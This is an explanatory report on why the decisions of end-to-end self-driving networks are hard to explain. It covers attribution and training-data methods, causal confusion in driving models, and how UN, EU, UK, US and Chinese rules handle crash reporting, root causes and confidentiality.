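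The usual reply to these arguments is that explaining one stop doesn't require explaining the whole policy. Rao supports this reply with a theorem under which the length of a local explanation grows only with log(Lr/δ), where r is the radius of the neighbourhood around the scene, L is the limit on how fast the network's output can change, and δ is the accepted error. The proof works when r is at most δ/L, because a single constant value is then accurate enough. For larger neighbourhoods, the proof assumes that a short program can return the right value in each of many small regions without storing those values, but this assumption isn't true in general.

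Even where the theorem holds, a locally accurate explanation can be of little use. Suppose that the planned braking changes by at most 2 m/s² per metre that the pedestrian moves, and investigators accept an error of 1 m/s². The statement "the car brakes at 8 m/s²" is then accurate for any position within half a metre of her real one, but it doesn't explain why the car brakes. A useful explanation also has to cover the alternatives people ask about, such as the same street without the pedestrian or without the brake lights ahead. Investigators can test a few of these in an exact replay, so better engineering could remove most of the limit for a single decision, but it cannot remove the limit for a short account of everything the car might do.

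### Explanations that disagree

Attribution methods often produce different explanations of the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, compared six of them on tabular, text and image data, but not on driving data. For a network that classified news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the 11 most important words. On images, the rank correlation was 0.90 between two methods that score whole patches, but 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and another method that scores single pixels.

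Of the 25 data scientists Krishna and colleagues interviewed, 21 had often seen explanation methods disagree. In 86% of responses to a separate survey, people either fell back on a rule of thumb, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know what to do.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues convincingly that much of this disagreement is only apparent, because the methods compute different quantities. For example, when a braking score is near its maximum, the gradient for a pedestrian can be close to zero while her Shapley value is large, and both numbers are correct. A conflict suggests a fault only if the methods explain the same output, use the same baseline and alter the input in the same way. Two expert witnesses with different heat maps could therefore both be right, and a court would first have to establish what each map measures.

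Models that perform equally well can also have different explanations. In *Rashomon in the Streets*, Spieker, Betten and colleagues (2025) trained many models to predict a car's action from a description of the positions and movements of surrounding objects. They kept 100 tree-based models and 32 neural networks that performed within 5% of the best of their kind, then compared how the models ranked the input features in real driving scenes. On a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings), the tree-based models scored 0.32 and the networks 0.07. The tree-based models agreed much better on the few most important features.

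Explanations of models that behave identically can differ without any of them being wrong, because each describes a different model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) reports systematic differences between the explanations of tree-based and linear models, even when the models made identical predictions. An investigator who has lost the exact software version therefore can't explain the car's decision by examining another version, even one that brakes at the same moments. Better tools won't change this, because the same behaviour can have different causes inside different networks.

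Spieker and colleagues suggest asking what reasons a good model could have for a prediction, instead of why this model made it. That may help engineers designing a system, but a crash investigator needs to know what happened in the network that was driving the car.

### Causes that lie seconds earlier

A driving policy π chooses an action a_t from the situation s_t, and the action helps determine the next situation:

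a_t = π(s_t), s_(t+1) = F(s_t, a_t)

F stands for everything that happens on the road between two decisions. An explanation of the action a_t takes s_t as given, although the car's earlier actions helped produce it.

Even a perfect explanation of a car's last decision before a crash can miss the cause, which may be an earlier decision. *ACAV* (2024) describes a crash recording from Apollo, an open-source driving system, in which the car decided to overtake another vehicle in violation of traffic rules. It later decided, correctly, to yield, but had too little time and space left. ACAV's software looks for the earlier events that led to the crash, and it cut this recording from 17 seconds to 4 without losing any critical frames.

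The same is true of the pedestrian example. If the car is driving at 50 km/h and brakes two cycles too late, it hits her at about 24 km/h. If it were driving at 30 km/h and started braking at the same moment, it would stop about 9 m short of her. The decision to pass a row of parked vans at 50 km/h, made before she was visible, therefore contributed to the collision, and no heat map of the late braking can show this.

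*ACTER* (2024) searches for a different sequence of the last k actions that would have avoided the failure. The number of possible sequences grows exponentially with k. With three options at each of 20 decisions, which cover two seconds, there are 3^20, or about 3.5 billion. Search methods can try only the promising sequences, but they must simulate how other road users would have reacted to each one, because the recording doesn't show this.

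Faster computers and better simulators would make these searches more reliable, but they wouldn't settle how far back to look. ACTER lets that distance, k, depend on the task. Almost any crash would have been avoided if the car had set off a minute later, but nobody would say the departure time explains the crash. Investigators have to decide which earlier actions the car should have taken differently, and that decision depends on traffic law and ideas of careful driving as well as on causes.

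### Causes in the training data

If the car waited too long because it had learned from the wrong examples, engineers will want to know which ones. The most direct test is to remove some examples, retrain the network and see whether it brakes earlier. Influence functions, which Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, review, estimate the result without retraining:

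I(z, z_test) = −∇L(z_test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here z is a training example, z_test is the scene with the late braking, and L is the network's error. ∇ is the gradient with respect to the network's weights, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training error. The result estimates how the error in the late-braking scene would change if z counted slightly more in training. A positive value means z made the braking worse.

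The need for storage is an engineering limit, and it is shrinking. As *Toward Efficient Influence Function* (2025) points out, the gradient for each example is as large as the model. For a driving model with 10 billion weights at 2 bytes each, that is 20 gigabytes per example, or 14 petabytes for the 700,000 video segments in NVIDIA's reasoning dataset. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) compresses the gradients and needs up to 20 times less storage than an earlier compressed method, with results at least as good. Its tests covered models with up to 70 billion weights and datasets of up to 3.8 million examples, so the size of a driving model is no longer an obstacle in itself.

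Estimates of how much a training example influenced a decision are hard to interpret. *Concept Influence* (2026) notes that the derivation of these estimates typically assumes a single best setting of the weights, whereas large networks have many settings that work about equally well. The contribution of any one example also shrinks as the dataset grows. Engineers are therefore more likely to learn something from a group of examples, such as all the clips in which a driver slowed behind lit brake lights. They can check the estimate by retraining the network without that group.

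No attribution method can rank an example that isn't in the dataset. If the car braked late because its training data included very few people stepping out from behind vans, the most influential clips might all show good driving. Engineers would have to notice the gap themselves, add clips of this situation and test the retrained car.

### The wrong cue for the right action

A network that imitates human drivers can learn to rely on something that merely accompanies the right action. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes an imaginary car whose camera also films the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network could match the recordings well by braking only when the light is on. It would fail on the road, because the light comes on only after the car has begun to brake.

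Their experiments used simple control tasks and Atari games. Some networks received the expert's previous action as an extra input, shown in the games as a number on the screen. All the networks imitated held-out recordings almost perfectly, but those with the extra input needed far more training recordings to match the others when acting on their own, or failed completely. They also reproduce results from another group's driving tests in a video game. A network that received the car's past positions predicted human driving better than one that didn't, but when it drove the car itself, it went only 54% as far and had nearly twice as many collisions, though the collision counts varied widely.

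As a remedy, De Haan and colleagues trained one network that could work with any subset of its inputs, tried different subsets in the task itself, and kept the subset that earned the highest rewards. This largely fixed the problem in their tests, but the method needs inputs that separate neatly into distinct factors, and camera images don't.

Researchers later found the same problem in driving and named some of its forms. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) describes the "copycat problem", in which a policy largely repeats its previous action. *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (2021) addresses the "inertia problem", in which a car that has stopped tends to stay stopped.

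Current driving models may detect an obstacle yet still plan a path into it. Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, tested Alpamayo 1.5 with stationary obstacles in simulated lanes. A simple probe could detect an obstacle almost perfectly from the model's internal visual values, yet 58.1% of the planned paths ran into it. Removing the record of the car's recent motion shifted the planned path forwards or backwards about 12 times as much as blanking the cameras did. That ratio overstates the problem, because any planner needs to know the car's current speed.

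The stronger evidence comes from 24 simulated runs in which the car ahead stopped and Alpamayo had to brake. It slowed by about 2 m/s but still hit the car in 13 of them. When Cercola and colleagues steered the path generator using the obstacle's exact position, without changing any weights, there were no collisions. The model could therefore brake as needed, but what it had detected had too little effect on its plan. The failure may depend on the scene or the simulator, since in Nguyen and colleagues' simulator the same model always stopped for obstacles unless they inserted false text.

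Good average results can also hide a physically irrelevant cause of a decision. In *CADET*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed road users one at a time from the input of SparseDrive, an end-to-end planner, and measured how far the planned path moved. Relevant road users had 9.5 times as much influence on average as irrelevant ones, but in some frames an irrelevant one moved the path as far as a relevant one. Suppressing the irrelevant ones changed the standard error measures by less than 0.1 m, so those measures would not have revealed the dependence.

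Guo and colleagues judge relevance mainly by whether an object is in the car's path and how soon the two could collide. A van parked at the kerb would score close to zero, although a careful driver slows down because somebody might step out from behind it. Their software could wrongly flag this caution as a fault.

Recordings can't separate a false cue from a true one that it always accompanies, as with the pedestrians and brake lights. Experiments can, but only if engineers think to test the cue. Retraining may also help. *CausalVAD* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) adds a component that adjusts for the driving context during training, and reports better robustness in scenes designed to induce causal confusion. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) still describes such shortcuts as an open problem, and notes that planners can score competitively using only the car's own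 motion and route.

### Too few critical events

Human drivers usually brake long before a situation becomes critical, so recordings of human driving contain few critical situations. Cercola and colleagues searched nuScenes, a widely used collection of city driving recordings, for moments when a car was still approaching a stationary obstacle in its path at speed, and found only a handful of frames. If one test scene in 1,000 is critical, an explanation method could give the wrong cause for every critical scene and still be right in 99.9% of scenes.

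Small samples allow only weak conclusions. After n tests without an error, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. To show that a method gives the wrong cause in fewer than 1% of critical scenes, testers would need about 300 such scenes with known causes and no mistakes. Likewise, the 24 runs without a collision are consistent with a true collision rate of up to 12%.

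Testers can create critical scenes in simulation and plant the cause, so that they know the right answer. On an artificial benchmark of this kind, CADET identified irrelevant influences with an F1 score of 0.92, compared with 0.50 for the next-best method that needed no retraining. But results may not carry over from one kind of image to another. When Cercola and colleagues moved their obstacle detector from one simulator to another, it could no longer distinguish scenes with a hazard from those without. Retraining it on the new images helped, but it still had trouble telling stopped cars from moving ones.

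More test tracks and better simulators would reduce this problem, but engineers can't use them to test situations that nobody has thought of, and some crashes will happen in such situations.

### An interpretable policy from the start

Rudin proposes building models that people can follow directly instead of explaining black boxes. The explanation is then the calculation itself, so the two can't differ. Rudin calls it a myth that such models must be less accurate, but the evidence comes mostly from data with meaningful features. For example, three rules about age and past crimes predict re-arrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial tool in US courts that needs more than 130 inputs.

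A planner that works from an object list has this kind of data, but a network that works from camera images doesn't. Rudin acknowledges that deep learning has major advantages in computer vision but argues that designers can build some forms of interpretability into vision networks without losing accuracy.

The relevant driving results come from closed-loop tests, in which the planner's actions change what it encounters next. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) reports that an end-to-end planner outperformed earlier methods on the Bench2Drive benchmark with a success rate of only 48.64%. According to the paper, causal confusion explains why performance drops from open-loop to closed-loop tests. The low success rate leaves room for interpretable planners to outperform opaque ones, but doesn't show that they would.

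The Concept-Wrapper Network offers more direct support, since deciding through named concepts changed its benchmark results by less than 1%. However, only its last stage is interpretable, and the underlying planner was early and experimental. Performance may drop more with better planners. When Wagner and colleagues made ten driving models follow their own stated actions, eight improved, but the two best got worse.

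An interpretable final stage therefore seems worth trying where a planner already works from objects or concepts, but the case for replacing deep perception networks is much weaker. Even a fully readable planner could rely on the wrong cue or enter a dangerous situation several seconds too early. Engineers would be more likely to find the faulty rule in a readable planner before a crash, but only if they tested the right scene.

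## What current laws and vehicle regulations require

If the end-to-end car in the example brakes two cycles too late and hits the pedestrian, none of the main laws on automated driving clearly requires the company to explain what in its network delayed the braking. Companies must describe how they designed the system, store data from around the time of a crash and report the crash to an authority. A few rules also require them to identify causes, but do not specify how far into the software the explanation must go.

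The table shows the closest thing to an explanation of the late braking that each rule would produce.

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Closest thing to an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Adopted, not yet in force | Manufacturer's analysis of the crash, sent to the authority |
| Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | Adopted, but binding only where a country writes it into its own law | The same |
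| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | In force | Description of the design, and reports on safety in service |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Doesn't cover cars | None |
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | In force | Her own recorded data, and perhaps the "logic involved" |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Passed; full scheme planned for 2027 | Findings of a government inspector |
| US federal crash reporting | In force | A short crash narrative |
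| California's rules | In force; reporting under revision | Collision report and 30 seconds of sensor data |
| China's recorder standard | In force | Recorded data |

### The UN rules of June 2026

The UN's vehicle forum adopted its first worldwide rules for automated driving on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules comprise two texts that share a technical basis but differ in law, as Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains. UN Regulation No. 185 is for places such as the EU, Japan and South Korea, where an authority certifies a vehicle type before anyone can sell it. Countries that apply this regulation recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a template for a wider group that includes the United States,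 China and Canada.

Regulation No. 185 can't take effect before the end of January 2027. The United Nations (2026) notified governments on 30 July that the regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the countries in the agreement object within six months. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave an earlier estimate of about a month for the rules to take effect. The global technical regulation is a template and has no direct force. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each signatory should start a process to adopt all or part of it, or explain in writing why it can't.

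The central document in both texts is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. One claim in a safety case might be that the car avoids anyone who steps out from behind a parked van if hard braking can still prevent a collision. Smaller claims about detection, reaction time and brakes would support it, with evidence from simulations, test tracks and public roads. A safety case explains in advance how cars of that type ought to behave, but not why a particular car braked late.

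Japan's representative told the forum that the texts rely more on safety management, the safety case (the argument that the car is safe) and monitoring in service than on pass/fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Regulation* (2026). Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that there is no single performance threshold. The general standard is a "competent and careful human driver". Authorities also audit the manufacturer's safety management system, which is the set of processes it uses to identify risks, assign responsibility and control changes.

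In comments to NHTSA, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the United States, quotes a requirement in the draft that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause collisions". The Alliance objects that no driving system can meet an absolute ban, given blocked sensors, unpredictable people and the physics of stopping. The requirement concerns the car's behaviour on the road, so investigators could show from speed and braking data that late braking caused a collision without learning why the network braked late.

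### Reports that ask for a root cause

The duty to report comes closer to requiring an explanation. Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation that also commented on the draft, describes three kinds of report: prompt notice of critical events, a fuller report on serious ones soon afterwards, and periodic reports on trends. The Alliance adds that the reports would include "root cause determinations". Under the draft, an injury that needs medical attention triggers a report, so the collision with the pedestrian would probably have to be reported, but the hard stop that only spilled the passenger's coffee probably wouldn't.

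"Root cause" can mean several things. The company could answer that the software started braking 0.2 seconds late, that the network reacted slowly to a half-hidden person, or that its training data contained too few such scenes. Only the second and third answers would help an engineer prevent the next crash, and the company might not be able to prove either. *Expected impact of the deployment of Automated Vehicles in the EU* (Botsch and Huber, 2026), a study for the European Parliament, calls it "nearly impossible" to trace a specific failure of an end-to-end system to a single root cause. That is a little too pessimistic, since an exact replay and well-chosen experiments can rule out some causes. But a company without the right recordings could truthfully report that it doesn't know the root cause.

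Governments know about the problem but have postponed addressing it. The drafters wanted both texts to be technology-neutral and left questions specific to end-to-end systems to a second phase. According to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, Japan presented a plan for that phase in October 2026. The plan lists three difficulties with these systems: understanding how they decide, reproducing their behaviour, and analysing root causes after accidents. Japan proposes to identify the issues first, then discuss whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements, and only then amend the texts.

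The new working group first meets on 7 December 2026 and has until January 2029 to deliver its proposals. Its mandate calls for technology-neutral rules, which could make it awkward to write a duty that applies only to end-to-end cars.

Authorities still have little guidance on how to assess a neural network. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UK has pointed out that several vehicle regulations require a functional safety assessment, but the UN has no framework for assessing AI in a safety-critical system. The forum is working on background documents. GlobalAutoRegs' *Consolidated draft reference document* (2026) covers end-to-end systems and sorts the risks of AI by stage, from specification to monitoring in use. The Netherlands has proposed an "AI management system", under which companies would show that they control their data, training, testing and updates. This would give investigators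 a better design history, but the proposal deliberately leaves out test procedures for the AI in a particular product.

Some existing duties may be hard to enforce. In September 2026, the UK listed requirements in Regulation No. 185 that have no matching assessment provision. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) concerns a separate text on what evidence manufacturers should provide. The forum expects to vote on that text in March 2027.

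### European approval: testing what the car does

The EU already has its own rules for driverless cars. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers fully automated vehicles that carry people or goods in a predefined area or along a fixed route, as well as automated parking. The Commission has since amended it, and the current consolidated version dates from 24 March 2026.

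The 2022 text requires a manufacturer to submit, in triplicate, a description of the system. This must cover the functions, sensors and maps, a block diagram of the software, the intended behaviour in normal and emergency operation, and the "means by which the realization of ADS logic is determined". For the last item, a company with a modular planner could list the planner's rules and explain how it weighs them, while a company with an end-to-end network could describe the architecture and training. The authority could learn from either answer how the company made the system, but not how the system responds to a particular pedestrian.

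Under the regulation, the parts of the software that matter for approval also have an identification number. This number could help investigators find the exact version they need for a replay. But the manufacturer defines it, and it represents information relevant to the approval, so investigators would still have to check that it identifies the trained weights that were in the car.

Eriksson (2026), in *A Laboratory on the Road*, analyses this regulation as a response to opacity. Burrell had earlier distinguished three reasons why people can't see how algorithms work, and Eriksson adds a fourth, that some behaviour emerges only when a machine operates in an open, physical environment. Regulators have responded by limiting where the car may drive, testing the whole system's behaviour in scenarios instead of its components' mechanisms, and relying on road tests and monitoring after the car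 is on the market.

Testing behaviour is reasonable. Driving examiners also judge candidates by how they drive, and a test such as the dummy on the empty track can reveal something about how the network works. But scenarios designed to represent traffic tend to combine the same cues that traffic does, so they often can't show which cues the network relies on. To find out, an authority has to suspect a particular cue and design a test around it.

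Eriksson concludes that approval never resolves the uncertainties and risks, so regulators keep adjusting both the rules and the technology after the cars are on the road. This makes the public subjects in "a continuously extended laboratory". The description is harsh, since regulators do the same with medicines, but patients choose to take a medicine, whereas pedestrians have no say in whether the car drives down their street. The approach also makes crash reports more important, since they are supposed to reveal problems missed during approval.

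### Two European rights that mostly miss the car

The EU AI Act of 2024 contains an explicit right to an explanation. Article 86 lets a person demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It is meant for decisions such as a refused loan or job application, and the pedestrian can't use it, for two reasons:

- The right applies only to uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and driving a car isn't on that list. The closest entry covers safety components in the management of road traffic, such as software that controls traffic lights, and Article 86 expressly excludes that entry.
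- Article 2 removes products under EU vehicle approval law from almost all of the Act. Instead, the Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes future vehicle rules.

Those requirements include automatic logging and enough transparency for the organisation using a system to interpret the system's output. They could therefore apply to cars one day if the approval rules are amended, though the wording "take into account" gives the Commission considerable discretion.

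Under the Act's original timetable, Article 86 and the duties for Annex III systems were to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the duties for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027 at the latest, and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028 at the latest. Under either timetable, these provisions do not give a person hit by a car a right to an explanation.

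The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, is a less obvious source of a right to an explanation. Article 22 restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Where it applies, Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in February 2025, in the case of an Austrian woman who was refused a phone contract after an automated credit check. The court held that handing over a formula isn't enough, but that a counterfactual explanation, which describes how different personal data would have changed the result, could suffice.

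Being hit by a car is a significant effect, but it is much less clear that the car made a decision about the pedestrian based on her personal data. The planner would have produced the same path for anyone of the same size who moved in the same way. A lawyer could argue that the decision was based on personal data, since images of an identifiable person count as such, but the argument would be strained. The ordinary right to a copy of one's own data is probably more useful, because it might get her the video of herself if the company still has it and can identify her in it.

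The EU's revised Product Liability Directive may help people injured by self-driving cars in court, although it doesn't mention explanations. It covers products, including software, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. If an injured person presents a plausible claim, a court can order the company to disclose evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect, or that the defect caused the harm, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or causal link is likely. A company that can't explain its own network could then be at a disadvantage, because it would have to rebut the presumption.

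### British inspectors

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 gives investigators legal powers to find out what happened, rather than prescribing what the car must explain. An authorised company is responsible for how each self-driving vehicle drives. The government can demand information from that company, and withholding or falsifying safety information can be a crime.

The Act also creates statutory inspectors who can investigate incidents, enter premises, take evidence and require people to answer questions. Their purpose is to understand and reduce the risks of automated vehicles. The Act expressly excludes establishing blame or liability from that purpose, as is also the case in aircraft accident investigation.

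Inspectors could ask for a replay, interview the people who chose the training data and compare the answers, much as the NTSB did after Tempe. They can't compel a company to reveal what it doesn't know. The government planned to start the full scheme in the second half of 2027, so nobody yet knows how closely inspectors will examine a neural network.

### The United States and China

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles and don't need federal approval before selling them. If NHTSA later suspects a defect, it can choose to order a company to answer detailed questions, and the answers may include causes.

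The routine duty to report crashes comes from a standing order that NHTSA first issued in 2021, which covers crashes where automated driving or driver assistance was in use shortly beforehand. Under the June 2025 version, a company must report a crash within five days if, for example, someone died or the car hit a pedestrian. The form asks for the time, place, speed, damage and injuries, and for a narrative of what happened. The narrative could record only that the car was travelling at 50 km/h, a pedestrian entered the road, and contact occurred. In *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* (2026), NHTSA announced that it was seeking renewed clearance to collect these reports, with modifications.

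Safety cases remain optional under US federal rules. NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases and data reporting. The comment period runs until at least 31 July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

California's vehicle code goes further in some respects. It requires an autonomous vehicle to capture sensor data for at least 30 seconds before a collision and to keep the data for three years. Thirty seconds is long enough to include the moment in the Cruise crash when the woman stepped into the crosswalk, which the UN recorder's shorter window would not have covered.

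The state's Department of Motor Vehicles also receives a report on each collision within ten days. For years, it has required companies that test cars with a safety driver to explain, in language that a non-technical person can understand, why the automation disengaged. This is the closest any of these rules comes to requiring a readable reason for a single event. Companies have often met the requirement with a stock phrase such as "planning discrepancy", which nobody could use to find a fault. In 2025, the department proposed an overhaul that puts more weight on events such as system failures, stranded vehicles and hard braking.

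China has concentrated on recording. A mandatory national standard for automated driving recorders, GB 44497-2024, took effect on 1 January 2026, alongside standards for cybersecurity and software updates. China is also preparing a national safety rule. Its representative told the UN working party in January 2026 that the rule builds on the draft of Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and adds more detailed provisions. If those provisions cover how to analyse a failure, China could have an enforceable requirement before the UN group finishes its second phase.

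### Who may read the records

A company can meet every duty to record and report while the public, and sometimes the victims, learn almost nothing. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) summarises reporting by the news site Electrek on two crashes in the United States that illustrate this. Electrek matched the crashes to reports that Tesla had filed with NHTSA.

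On 6 October 2025, a 2020 Tesla Model 3 stopped in the centre lane of a Florida motorway at about 9.25 pm. A lorry clipped it and sent it into another lorry, and the 43-year-old driver died. On 31 October, another 2020 Model 3 stopped on a motorway in Mesa, Arizona, just after 3 am. A pickup truck struck it from behind, and its driver died. Tesla confirmed in its reports that both cars had a driver assistance system engaged and were stationary.

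Tesla's public reports don't explain why the cars stopped, because the company blacked out the crash narrative, the software version and the entry on whether the system was operating in its intended conditions. Tesla claimed all three as confidential business information, which NHTSA's form allows for these entries. Waymo usually leaves its narratives readable.

The hidden text might not answer the question. The drivers might have stopped the cars themselves, the system might have braked for something that wasn't there, or it might have stopped because a driver didn't respond to warnings. The text might mention one of these causes or only repeat that the car was stationary. Outsiders can't tell whether Tesla is withholding an explanation or has none.

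In the second case, the Dutch vehicle authority approved Tesla's driver assistance system FSD Supervised under UN Regulation No. 171 in April 2026. According to Popa, the authority sealed its safety review at Tesla's request. Because an approval in one country can lead to approvals in others, people across Europe may share the road with these cars without being able to read why the authority judged the system safe. The United Nations' introduction to the regulation stresses that drivers "always remain responsible". That makes the secrecy harder to defend, since drivers need to know when the system might stop in a lane with moving traffic.

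### The case for confidentiality

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation accepts that regulators need technical information, but is concerned about what happens to that information afterwards. A good safety case reveals design choices, test methods and the reasoning behind them, which may have taken years to develop. Authorities, outside laboratories and independent reviewers would all handle the document, and any of them could leak it. A reviewer who has assessed one company's system might also judge the next company against what the first one did, rather than against the regulation.

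The Alliance also argues that safety cases, crash analyses and recorder data would give claimants a large supply of material for lawsuits, because American courts let the parties demand each other's internal documents on a scale that is unusual elsewhere. It adds that an absolute duty not to cause collisions would make almost any of this material damaging. The Alliance therefore wants confidentiality agreements, redacted public versions, disclosure limited to the minimum that an assessment needs, and protection against the use of internal safety analyses as admissions.

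This second argument deserves more attention than the one about leaks. If anything engineers write frankly about a weakness can be used in court, they have a reason not to write it down, and the company will have less to tell an investigator. US law already addresses this problem to some extent by barring claimants from using the NTSB's crash reports as evidence in a suit for damages. The British ban on apportioning blame has a similar purpose. But the Alliance's remedy could leave an injured pedestrian without the only document that shows the company knew about the late braking.

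### The case for disclosure and independent review

Consumer Reports worries that if NHTSA adopted the UN approach but kept self-certification, a safety case could become a "documentation exercise" in which the manufacturer alone decides whether its system is safe enough. The organization asks for an independent assessment by the agency or outside experts.

The two organisations disagree about what "independent" should mean. The draft template calls for an independent review but doesn't specify whether the reviewer must come from outside the company. The Alliance wants to allow internal reviewers from a separate part of the company. It also claims that no country has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in the depth the draft envisages. If so, that is a reason to build the capacity. Relying on a company's own staff in the meantime would leave the weakness that Consumer Reports describes.

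Consumer Reports wants every crash report to state whether the car was outside its intended conditions, whether a relevant system failed, whether the car asked a person to take over, and whether remote staff were involved. Whether the car was outside its intended conditions is one of the three items that Tesla blacked out. Consumer Reports also asks for the distance driven with the system on, because a count of crashes means little without it. In a survey of 2,228 US adults in January 2026, 89% said that companies should have to report such incidents to regulators. The question was about reporting, so the result doesn't show how many people would want the reports made public.

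Detailed architecture, training methods and test results can have commercial value, and an authority can examine them in confidence. There is less reason to withhold a software version number or a paragraph about why a car stopped on a motorway. Neither seems likely to help a competitor, and other owners could use both to find out whether their own cars run the same software. For disputed cases, the Court of Justice described a workable procedure in the Austrian credit case. The company gives the alleged trade secret to the authority or court, which decides how much the other side may see.

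Secrecy can also arise between companies. Carmakers increasingly buy their driving software from specialists, and governments are considering whether to approve such a system separately from the car. In an October 2026 paper, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the UK and its vehicle authority warn that separate approval could lead to withheld information and unclear legal responsibility. The carmaker might then be questioned about a crash while its supplier holds the network, the training data and the only means of replaying the decision.

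## How an explanation requirement could be written and tested

Before writing a rule to fill the gaps in current law, an authority has to decide whether to require companies to explain their cars' decisions. It could instead require only a good safety record.

### Is a good safety record enough?

One argument against mandatory explanations comes from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still prescribe lithium without fully understanding why it stabilises mood. They rely on trials that measure whether patients get better. By the same reasoning, an authority should judge a fleet by comparing its collisions with those of human drivers. If a car whose decisions can't be explained hits fewer people than one whose decisions can, a rule that keeps it off the road leads to more deaths. *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley,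 Sparrow and Howard, 2022) reports that critics have called the preference for interpretable systems a "lethal prejudice" for this reason, though the paper defends interpretability.

A driver who brakes for a pedestrian acts before they can put a reason into words, and the reason they give afterwards may be a guess. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that people are often wrong about their own motives and invent reasons after the event. A rule that makes companies reveal a network's inner workings would therefore set a higher standard than any person meets. Zerilli and colleagues support a right to an explanation, but would prefer the kind of reasons a person gives, in terms of goals and beliefs, to details of the network's architecture.

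Hill's *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* splits the argument into two premises. The first is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and the second is that, if so, it is a mistake to worry that AI should be more transparent. For cars, the second premise is weaker. Thousands of cars may run the same network, so an unexplained fault can injure someone in another city the same evening. Engineers can also replay, alter and retrain a network, which nobody can do with a driver's brain.

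Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend a double standard that requires more explanation of algorithms than of people. Their example is Lion Air Flight 610, in which a faulty sensor misreported the angle of the Boeing 737 MAX, an automatic system pushed the nose down, and 189 people died. An explanation in terms of goals and beliefs would say that the system "believed" the aircraft was climbing and acted to correct this. That is accurate but of little use to an engineer, who needs to know that the system relied heavily on a single sensor. They also argue that people choose how to design an algorithm and so bear more responsibility for it than for another person's brain. They accept that the higher standard can be relaxed if it would block a valuable use of an opaque system.

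A safety record also takes a long time to build. In the United States, a little more than one person dies on the roads for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its cars do better, a company would need well over 200 million miles without a death. If it updates the software every few weeks, older versions will have driven most of those miles. A good average can also hide a fault that occurs only in particular situations, such as when someone steps out from behind a van.

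A safety record is still the best basis for deciding whether a fleet may drive. After a rare crash, though, somebody has to decide what to repair and who should pay, and a fleet's average safety record isn't enough to settle either question. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) links explainability to tracing faults for injury claims and investigations. The International Transport Forum recommends designing AI systems to explain how specific inputs lead to specific decisions, so that known risks don't return. These are good reasons to require explanations after particular events, as well as a test of how safely the car drives.

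### Levels of transparency for different people

IEEE 7001, a standard from the engineering body IEEE, divides transparency into levels that an assessor can check. Its scope includes vehicles with automated driving systems. *IEEE P7001* (2021), by Winfield, Booth and colleagues, who helped to draft the standard, describes separate scales for users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. Each scale starts at 0, for no transparency, and can go up to 5. The table gives the paper's shortened version of two scales, as they apply to robots.

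| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A device that records and plays back the events around an accident |
| 2 | An interactive or simulated version of the manual | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and outputs |
| 3 | A "why did you just do that?" function | The same log in a standard format, with high-level decisions added |
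| 4 | A "what would you do if…?" function | The reasons for those decisions as well |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools for visualising the log as well |

A designer can choose among the users' levels, but the investigators' levels build on each other, which can give odd results. For example, Uber's log in Tempe would reach only level 2 unless it followed a standard format, even though it contained the system's predictions and planned paths.

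Level 4 for investigators comes closest to requiring an explanation of a single decision. To award it, an assessor checks whether the log contains reasons. A car that stores its reasoning traces might pass even if its path depends mostly on something other than that reasoning. The drafters define transparency as information that is "honest", which excludes anything false or deceptive, but no level includes a test of whether a network's stated reason is true.

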